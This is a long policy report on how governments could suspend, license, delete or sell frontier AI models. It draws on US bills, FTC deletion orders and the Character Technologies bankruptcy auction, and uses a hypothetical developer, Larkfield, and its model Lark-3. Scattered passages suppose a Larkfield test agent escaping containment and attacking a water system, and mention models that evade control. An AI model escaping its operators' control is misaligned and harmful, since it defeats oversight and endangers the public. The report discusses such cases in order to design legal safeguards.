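|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | The government | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| **On what evidence** | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency, such as loss of control | A judgment that the model is unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
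| **What it stops** | Development, release or internal use of a model | A system offered to others | Release of a model | Release or use of a model |
| **For how long** | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable | No limit reported | Not settled | No limit reported |
| **Appeal** | Fast hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | No special procedure reported | Federal court | A judge decides from the start |

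All four target models rather than the company's right to do business. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended Lark-3 under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could go on selling its older models. The Secretary would need a separate finding to stop Lark-4.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, but must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires a full written finding, and the Secretary must make a fresh finding to keep a model off for longer than 90 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must justify the order, so the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the risk has passed.

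The Act covers internal use, so the Secretary could stop Larkfield's tests after the water attack. The kill switch bill probably would not apply, because it covers only systems offered to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but as written it probably would not have covered that intrusion either.

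The station attack might fall outside the FRONTIER Act, which covers chemical weapons only where the model gives help that is "not otherwise publicly available". Larkfield could again argue that the killer might have found the instructions in a library. Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, so it would not cover an attack with poisonous gas.

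A developer might also decide to pay a fine and keep its model running. Defying a suspension costs up to $10 million a day for each violation under the FRONTIER Act, and up to $20 million a day under the kill switch bill. The developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so it could pay either penalty for a single violation and keep most of its revenue. Wilfully defying a FRONTIER order is also a crime, and executives may fear prosecution more than the fine.

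Requiring an imminent risk protects developers from hasty orders but makes the power hard to use early. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. Without this ability, officials who found poor containment at Larkfield might have to wait to act until an escape was likely.

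The Act does make large developers register. After a transition period, a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to file a statement about its ownership and pay a fee to develop or run a frontier model. Running a model without filing would cost it $10,000 a day. This resembles a licence, but the registration clause in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives officials no power to refuse or cancel a statement because a model is dangerous. The Act would license only the outside organisations that assess the largest developers, and the government could revoke those licences.

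### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. The original FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the kill switch bill with the Homeland Security Committee. The senators had published no text when Stan described their talks in September, and Anthropic's draft was a proposal for legislators to adopt. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

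Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, including duties like those California, New York and Illinois have enacted. The revised version would let states keep stricter rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

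Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That improves the prospects for stricter rules, but Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override him. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is some room for agreement because members of both parties support several of the ideas.

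### Proposals for a real licence

Under a power to suspend, a model stays in use unless an official acts. A licence requires the developer to get permission first, so the model stays off the market if the agency has doubts or too few staff to test it.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for licensing the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

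The idea returned in late 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with outside organisations doing the testing. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they were used even internally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait".

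A third bill would leave the decision largely to the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, MeriTalk reports. This would protect companies from endless delay, but a model that is especially hard to test could reach the public because the agency ran out of time.

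Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need approval from a new federal authority. Each would have to reapply every ten years. Jayapal calls this permission a charter, the term the United States uses for national banks. It would work as a licence and would not replace the company's state charter.

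Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that Jayapal's plan is a framework, not an introduced bill, and does not define "AI company". Because Congress itself would decide on the largest companies, a developer's future could depend on the votes of members who had received campaign money from its executives or its rivals' executives. An agency with written standards and a duty to hold hearings would be safer.

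### Losing the government as a customer

An agency can also refuse to buy from a company. Under US procurement rules, officials can debar a contractor, usually for no more than three years, after a conviction or other serious evidence that it is irresponsible. They can suspend it for a shorter time while they investigate. Both measures are meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so officials are supposed to consider whether the company can be trusted now.

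The US government barred the oil company BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after BP agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which had killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's existing contracts continued. The government lifted the ban in March 2014, when BP accepted five years of outside checks on its safety and ethics, partly to become eligible for new contracts again.

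Exclusion would have less effect on a developer that sells mainly to businesses and the public, and it would not stop anyone else from using a dangerous model. The reasons for it can also have little to do with safety. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 after the company questioned how the military was using its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

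### Capture, politics and flight

Opponents of licensing often warn that it would protect the largest companies. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can cope with an application that would ruin a start-up, and it can help to write the rules. Anthropic's draft, for example, would have set the terms on which the government could stop the company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

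Thresholds partly address this objection. The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment only of companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $5 billion. Few start-ups would come near those figures. But the companies covered would choose and pay their own assessors, and an assessor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid this problem if the government could recruit enough qualified people.

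A regulator may also hesitate because too many people rely on the company. California's regulator never took Pacific Gas and Electric beyond the first of six steps towards losing its licence. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on Lark-3, an official might hesitate over Larkfield too. A 45-day suspension is easier to order than a permanent revocation, especially if customers have arranged a second supplier.

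The government's treatment of Anthropic makes political misuse a serious concern. Within five months, the same administration excluded the company from military work after a policy dispute and then sent a letter forcing its best models offline. The second decision may have been justified, but Anthropic had no ordinary way to make the government prove that it was.

Refusing to pass a licensing law would not remove that danger, because the export powers already exist. A statute that required written reasons, a time limit and a judge would give developers more protection than they have today. The FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to avoid this procedure by citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Anthropic's draft goes further and would bar every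 department except Commerce from suspending a model, whatever the reason. That would protect companies better, but it would be dangerous if Commerce failed to act.

Developers might also move abroad, or lose customers to foreign rivals that take less care. The EU regulates access to its market, so a company that sells a model there must follow EU rules wherever it trained the model. The United States could do the same, and few developers would give up American customers. This would not help against a foreign company whose test agent escaped and attacked an American water system, since that company might never have planned to sell in the United States.

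Frequent suspensions could make the problem worse. The June order cut off British users without warning, and Mondaq advises businesses to plan for the next interruption. Foreign governments that expect more interruptions have a reason to fund their own developers, which American officials could not suspend.

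## Can a court order the model destroyed?

A suspended model stays on its developer's computers and can run again when the suspension ends. A model deletion order is an attempt by a court or agency to get rid of the files for good. The best-known orders come from cases that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against the businesses behind a photo app, a children's diet app and a chain of pharmacies, none of them frontier developers.

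### Three deletion orders

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition automatically for most users and gave them no way to switch it off. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

The FTC's settlement with Everalbum became final in May 2021. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It gave the company 90 days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, such as pictures of their faces, and any "face embeddings" (strings of numbers that describe a face) created without the person's consent.

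Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a sworn compliance report a year later. The FTC could demand records and interview willing staff, but the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's computers.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a diet app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The Justice Department, which brought the case at the FTC's request, accused the companies behind the app of collecting children's health information without their parents' permission. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, and a court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022.

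WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with children's data from Kurbo, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). They had to swear that they had done so. They also had to delete the data unless a parent consented to their keeping it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that the companies had to tell the FTC how they had notified parents and for how many accounts.

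Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC accused it of failing to test the system's accuracy, check the quality of its images or train its staff properly, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and required it to delete its customers' images and any models derived from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images, according to the HIPAA Journal, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

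Rite Aid was in Chapter 11 at the time, so it also needed the bankruptcy court's approval to sign the FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023). A federal judge entered the order in February 2024.

### The fruit of unlawful data

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from "either the data or any algorithm developed using it". She traced the FTC's authority to order deletion to its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", according to the law firm Mintz (2024). She also compared deletion with making a company give up money it earned by deceiving customers. Some earlier FTC orders had made companies delete the data but let them keep their algorithms (Weil, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021).

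All three companies agreed to their orders, and Everalbum gave up its right to appeal, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that resisted.

Slaughter's reasoning would not justify destroying Lark-3 after the station attack if Larkfield had obtained its training data lawfully. A state that searched the enormous body of text Larkfield used might well find a violation. But Larkfield could reply that destroying the whole model was not "reasonably tailored" to the misuse of a few people's data.

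The Rite Aid case comes closer to what the station victims would need, because the FTC objected mainly to careless use of the system. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* finds that regulators and litigants now seek deletion of AI whose use, not creation, causes harm, and concludes that this remedy is often inappropriate. Even in Rite Aid's case, nobody had to prove that the models were too dangerous to exist, and the company could have resumed using face recognition after five years.

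The FTC has since become less willing to use the remedy. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). A later settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match required no deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. But state attorneys general still cite the older orders, most recently when they asked a judge to exclude some of Character Technologies' models from the company's bankruptcy sale.

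European privacy law has the same limit. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that regulators could order a developer to erase a model built by using personal data unlawfully. The EDPB (2024) told them to consider first whether erasing part of the data would be enough, and whether the developer could retrain the model. It also said that the original violation should not affect the later use of a finished model that demonstrably processes no personal data. Such a model could still be dangerous, for example by helping someone make poison gas.

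### Other ways to reach a dangerous model

A judge can order a company to stop an unlawful activity regardless of where its training data came from. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. xAI's lawyers said the company had already put strict safeguards in place. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the group that brought the case had made such a video on the day the company denied in writing that it was possible. The order covered particular kinds of output, and xAI kept the model.

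An injunction also has to rest on an existing legal right. In August 2026 an American appeals court threw out an order that would have barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's website. The judges thought Amazon would probably lose under the computer crime statutes it relied on (Mondaq, *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026). Families suing over the station attack could claim damages for past deaths, but to obtain an order about the future they would also have to show that Lark-3 still threatened them.

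An attorney general suing over a public nuisance can act for everyone at risk. Governments have long destroyed dangerous property on similar grounds. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten poultry in a cold store without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. Unlike rotten poultry, Lark-3 can be used safely, and millions of people use it that way. A judge would want to know why Larkfield couldn't block questions about poison gas instead.

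Courts also disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. Larkfield does control Lark-3 as long as it runs the model only on its own servers.

Product recall is a poorer fit because a company can comply without deleting the model. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars by installing a new version. Larkfield could update Lark-3 in much the same way and keep the old weights. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but withdrawal does not require deletion either.

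A legislature could fill the gap. Minnesota has banned technology that "nudifies" people's photos, and a federal judge refused in September 2026 to block the ban (Kim, 2026, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). That law deals with one harmful function, whereas California considered a much broader power in 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have allowed

SB 1047 was a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The June draft expressly let a court order "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) notes that a court could do this only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The July version still mentioned deletion, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

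The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* does not expressly give courts the power to order a model destroyed. It would have let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The attorney general could have argued that those words covered deletion, but a developer would have answered that legislators had deliberately removed that power from the bill.

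A new statute should explicitly allow courts to order a model deleted. It should also require a judge to find that the model is likely to cause mass harm and that no filter, restriction or suspension would be enough, a test few models would meet.

Larkfield might still demand compensation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts have made exceptions for property that endangers others. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order cedar trees cut down without paying for the value of the living trees, because they carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards.

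### Finding every copy

Suppose a judge orders Larkfield to destroy Lark-3. The weights might take up a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of portable drives. Investigators can search for exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so the search would miss a copy that someone had compressed or adjusted.

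| Copy | What the order could require | What the court could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Production servers | Larkfield deletes the files and ends the service | Experts can inspect the known machines and check that the service is off |
| Backups | Larkfield erases them or destroys their encryption keys | That the listed backups are unreadable, but not that the list is complete |
| Cloud hosts | Each host deletes its copies | The host's own storage records, which Larkfield does not control |
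| Customers' modified versions | Larkfield deletes those it stores and notifies customers who hold others | Deletion on Larkfield's servers; elsewhere, mostly the customers' word |
| Smaller models trained on Lark-3's outputs | Larkfield deletes its own | Larkfield's training records; for other firms' models, only signs of copying |
| Stolen or published weights | Known websites remove the files | That a link no longer works, but not how many copies people have kept |
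| Staff's knowledge | Larkfield does not rebuild the model | Large training runs at Larkfield, but not what former employees remember |

A sworn statement deters lying, but an honest manager can still be mistaken. In 2014, workers clearing a government laboratory near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, although the United States had supposedly gathered its remaining stocks in one secure laboratory decades earlier. An engineer's forgotten backup would be much easier to overlook. Nobody can test a hidden copy of Lark-3 the way the Dutch campaigners could test Grok.

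Cloud companies may object to orders in cases they had no chance to contest. In May 2026 a Texas judge ordered Google, which was not a party to the case, to remove a subcontractor's photographs of a data centre linked to xAI within 72 hours of receiving the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas Court Orders Google to Remove Information Posted by User* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, called the order "pretty clearly unconstitutional" as it applied to Google. A judge who wants a cloud host to delete Lark-3 would do better to make the host a defendant. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' models promptly.

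Many customers modify a model through fine-tuning, a short period of further training on their own data. If Larkfield stores the modified versions, it can delete them, though some customers will lose work unrelated to the attack. SB 1047's June draft included modified versions in its definition of a "full shutdown" only if the developer controlled them.

Companies also train smaller models to imitate a large model's answers, which is called distillation. An order that copied Everalbum's "in whole or in part" wording could cover Larkfield's own small models. It would not cover a rival that had trained a model on Lark-3's answers, and that model might never have learned anything about poison gas. Testing what such a model can do would protect the public better than tracing where it came from.

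In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not eliminate them all.

Deletion is therefore most useful for a closed model that nobody has stolen. It would stop the next amateur chemist from opening an app and asking Lark-3 for help. If thousands of people already had the weights, the order would mainly stop Larkfield from running a model that others could still use. The judge could also forbid Larkfield from training a similar model and could check its computing records, but former employees would still know how they had built Lark-3.

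### Keeping the evidence

Destroying Lark-3 immediately could ruin the victims' case. The families in the station case have to prove that Lark-3 made a difference, so their experts would want to ask the model the killer's questions again, with and without a better filter. For a fair test, they would need the weights and the filters, hidden instructions and settings that Larkfield used at the time. After the water attack, investigators would want to repeat the test to learn how the agent escaped.

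Everalbum's order let the company keep material that it needed to preserve for pending litigation or that a government agency had requested. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why and, within 30 days after the duty to keep the material ended, swear that it had deleted the material.

A company that deletes a model on its own initiative takes a legal risk. If an American federal court finds that the company destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

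The evidence may have to last for many years, because some station survivors could fall ill long after the attack. Larkfield might not exist by then, so someone else would have to preserve the model. Similarly, after most of Rite Aid's bankruptcy cases closed in December 2025, the trustee of the RAD Liquidating Trust, which is winding up the company, was still dealing with a class-action plaintiff over the handover of chat data.

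The best compromise is sealed custody. Larkfield would delete every working copy and give one encrypted copy to a custodian, such as a national laboratory. Cryptographers can split the key into five parts so that any three can decrypt the copy, but two reveal nothing about the key. The court, Larkfield, the victims' lawyers, a regulator and an independent expert could each hold one part.

Experts would run approved tests on a computer with no network connection and take away the results but not the weights. Lawyers in software disputes already examine secret source code in much the same way, on an isolated computer in a locked room.

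A sealed copy could still leak, and the custodian might be tempted to use it. An intelligence agency, for example, might want a model that can break into water systems. The judge should limit who may open the copy and for what purpose, require a record of every test, and set a destruction date that only a court can extend.

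## Can the technology pass to another owner?

If no court orders Lark-3 destroyed, a bankrupt Larkfield AI will probably sell it to pay its creditors. In the United States the sale would normally take place under Section 363 of the bankruptcy code. Character Technologies is now selling its business this way.

### How a Section 363 sale works

A company in Chapter 11 can keep selling its usual goods and services, but it needs the judge's approval to sell anything outside its ordinary business, such as a factory, a patent or the whole company. Creditors get notice and a hearing. Many of these sales happen within 60 to 90 days of the start of a case, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

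The company usually begins by signing a contract with an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse. That contract sets a minimum price and the terms that other bidders must match. In return, the company promises to pay the opening bidder a break-up fee and its expenses if another bidder wins, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024). If rival bids arrive by the deadline, the company holds an auction.

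A lender with a claim on the asset can often bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) described a $150 million opening bid of this kind in the bankruptcy of Stream TV, a developer of 3D screens. If Larkfield had pledged Lark-3 to its lenders, they could take over the model in the same way, without paying any cash that could go to the victims.

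The judge then decides whether to approve the winning bidder. Judges generally ask whether the company has a sound business reason to sell, whether creditors had fair notice, whether the buyer acted in good faith, and whether its offer is the "highest or otherwise best". Under that last test, a company can choose a slightly lower bid from a buyer who is more certain to pay, but the aim is still to get the most for creditors.

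Victims may prefer a buyer who offers less money. In 2024 the satirical website The Onion tried to buy Infowars, the media business of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, with the support of families who had won defamation judgments against him over the Sandy Hook school shooting. The Onion offered $1.75 million in cash, half as much as a company linked to Jones offered, and some of the families agreed to give up part of their share so that other creditors would receive more. Judge Christopher Lopez refused to approve the sale. "I don't think it's enough money," he said, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Bankruptcy judge rejects The Onion's bid to buy Alex Jones' Infowars*. Two months later he ruled out any further bid with a non-cash element, according to KIOS's *Judge denies Sandy Hook families' deal for a new auction* (2025).

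The usual test does not cover whether the buyer can run the technology safely. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the court's timetable for Character Technologies. After the auction, creditors and others could still object, but only to the conduct of the auction, changes to an opening bidder's contract, or a winner's ability to perform the contracts it was taking over. They could also object to the choice of winner if the winner had not been an opening bidder.

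In some industries another authority checks the buyer. The company that bought the Lac-Mégantic railway needed its own certificate of fitness, and the buyer of an American nuclear power station needs the nuclear regulator's consent. Nobody has a similar duty to check the buyer of an AI model.

A bankruptcy judge can still take public safety into account. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankrupt company could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic oil in violation of state safety law. A federal statute also requires companies in Chapter 11 to obey state law when they manage their property. An attorney general could rely on both to oppose the sale of Lark-3 to a reckless buyer, but would first need a state law restricting who may hold or run such a model.

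### Which claims follow the technology

Someone who buys a company's assets, rather than its shares, usually does not take on its debts. Courts make exceptions, known as successor liability, if the buyer agreed to accept the debts, if the sale was a merger in disguise or a fraud on creditors, or if the buyer is really the old company under a new name. Some states, including California, can also hold a buyer responsible for injuries from the seller's older products if the buyer continues the same product line.

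A Section 363 sale removes most of that risk. The judge can transfer the assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, and creditors then claim against the sale money instead. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that American Airlines had bought the assets of a bankrupt rival, TWA, free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees. Closing the sale quickly also helps, because an appeal usually can't undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer.

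But the buyer is not protected against claims from people who never had a fair chance to object to the sale. In 2009 a new company bought most of General Motors' business out of bankruptcy, free of nearly all earlier claims. Staff at the old company knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags, but the owners of those cars received no direct notice of the sale. General Motors' own compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2016 an appeals court in New York ruled that the sale order could not block the owners' claims.

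The families in the station attack would know about their claims, so a buyer could probably take Lark-3 free of those claims. If the model helped another killer after the sale, the new victims could sue the buyer for its own carelessness. The risk of such a suit gives a rich buyer a reason to improve the safeguards, but little reason to a buyer without enough assets to pay damages, such as a company set up just to make the purchase.

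### Character Technologies before its bankruptcy

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired both men and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). Character Technologies kept its app, its users and about 100 employees, and its top lawyer became interim chief executive.

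By then Sewell Setzer III had died. His mother told a Senate committee that a chatbot had presented itself to him as a romantic partner and a psychotherapist (Garcia, 2025). *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that in 2025 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that the app had caused her suicide, and that another mother sued over her daughter's suicide attempt. According to Fortune (2026), the parents of a 17-year-old alleged that a chatbot had described murdering them as a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

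Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several suits brought by families. By October, it had preliminary settlements with five families, but the US government and authorities in Britain, Italy, Russia and Australia were still investigating it, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the cost of computing power and skilled staff.

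Disney threatened the company in September 2025 because its users could chat with unauthorised versions of Disney characters. A year later, Disney hired the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and then most of its staff. According to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, 66 of the 86 employees moved, and Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years. Some of them kept the chatbots running for their former employer.

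Disney also offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. It insisted on completing that deal through bankruptcy because Character Technologies was short of cash and faced growing legal risks, according to court filings described in Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*.

### The auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and debts at $50 million to $100 million each. Disney was the opening bidder for the licence, but nobody had yet offered to take over the app. The company planned to close the app if no one did, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

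A large group of state attorneys general objected to the Disney deal. They argued that Disney had made the company less attractive to other bidders by hiring its staff, and had "locked down" the sale before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, also objected to the sale process. Judge Brendan Shannon let the process go ahead but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. Realtid reports that the parties can ask him to consider the releases separately later.

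The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, appeared on 14 November, a day after it was formed. It offered $10 million for the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' data. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal its investment plans, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that the contract would require foreign investors to identify themselves only to Character Technologies.

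Russ (2026) reported on 24 November that a court filing had identified the backer as an affiliate of Octave, an investment firm, and that Shannon had then said he would accept Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. The backer's identity therefore became public a week before the auction, but nobody had to examine whether the backer knew how to run a chatbot for vulnerable users.

The contract signed on 16 November gave those users few protections. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Character Technologies gave assurances about consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale. It also required a court order protecting it from claims over "any user interactions" before the sale, so anyone harmed by an earlier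 conversation would have to seek payment from the bankrupt company.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed this sale too. The app had more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and its owner had told users that it did not sell their personal information. At a minimum, the states wanted the judge to exclude from the sale sexual chats with minors and chats in which users discussed their health, self-harm or eating disorders. They cited the statute that requires bankrupt companies to obey state law and a federal law that generally requires parental consent before a company discloses the data of a child under 13 (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*).

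They also asked Shannon to exclude models trained on these chats. Mondaq reports that Kentucky's attorney general alleges the company used people's conversations to fine-tune its model and concealed how it used children's data. The company acknowledges that it trains on users' conversations. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) points out that deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built each model.

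That check may be feasible, because Character Technologies told the buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from. But it would take time, and at the rate the company was losing money before it filed, a month's delay would cost about a third of the cash that the app eventually attracted. The cost is probably lower now that most of the staff are on Disney's payroll.

The court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect people's data. Lucy Thomson was appointed on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction. Her role covers the company's AI assets as well as its chat records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general. Her task is to assess privacy, not the chatbots' safety.

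Bidding on 1 December more than doubled the price. Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid worth about $32 million, made up of $24.7 million in cash and other benefits, CNA reported. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. A third company, Immersive Holdings, will get the app if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase.

Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to The Character.AI Team (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. This is a substantial concession to the states. However, the transferred chats may include those of children who gave a false age, and the models are still for sale, including anything they learned from children. The company denies that it is selling to a data broker. It says that the buyer will keep the app running and that adults' data must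 be transferred so that they can still use their accounts.

Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general and the privacy ombudsman asked him on 3 December to postpone the hearing by seven days. As of 4 December he had approved neither sale.

Two alleged suicides are not mass harm, and Character Technologies is not a frontier developer. Futurism reported that it had given up trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and turned to entertainment. The states' main arguments also concern private data, so the case will not establish whether a judge can block the sale of a model because it might help someone kill. But it does show how little time there may be to raise that question, since the company hopes to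 complete both sales by 31 December, 80 days after it filed.

### Sale, licence and hiring

Much of what made Character Technologies valuable had left before the bankruptcy case began. Google's 2024 deal was worth $2.7 billion, and Disney expects to pay the company's former employees $180 million. The two sales now before Judge Shannon would bring in $44.7 million in cash. The families and other creditors have a claim on that cash, but not on Disney's payments to the former employees.

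Unlike a sale of assets, a licence lets the owner keep the model while someone else uses it, so several companies can end up running the same technology. Under American law, a company with a licence to use a patent or software can usually keep using it even if the owner goes bankrupt and cancels the contract. Larkfield could therefore sell or destroy its own copy of Lark-3 and still leave a working copy with an earlier licensee.

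Licences can also obstruct a sale. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that AI companies often depend on data, software or models that belong to others. A bankrupt company often can't transfer its rights to use them without the owners' consent, so the buyer of Lark-3 might have to negotiate with a dozen suppliers before it could lawfully run the model.

A rival could gain Larkfield's knowledge, though not its files, by hiring its engineers. They could join the week after the attack, and California, where many of them would probably live, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor.

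| | Sale of assets | Licence | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bankruptcy court** | Must approve a major sale after the filing | Must approve a major new licence after the filing | Cannot stop staff from leaving, but can refuse releases from liability |
| **Merger control** | Covers large purchases | Usually covers exclusive licences only | Uncertain in the US; in Britain, hiring a team can count as a merger |
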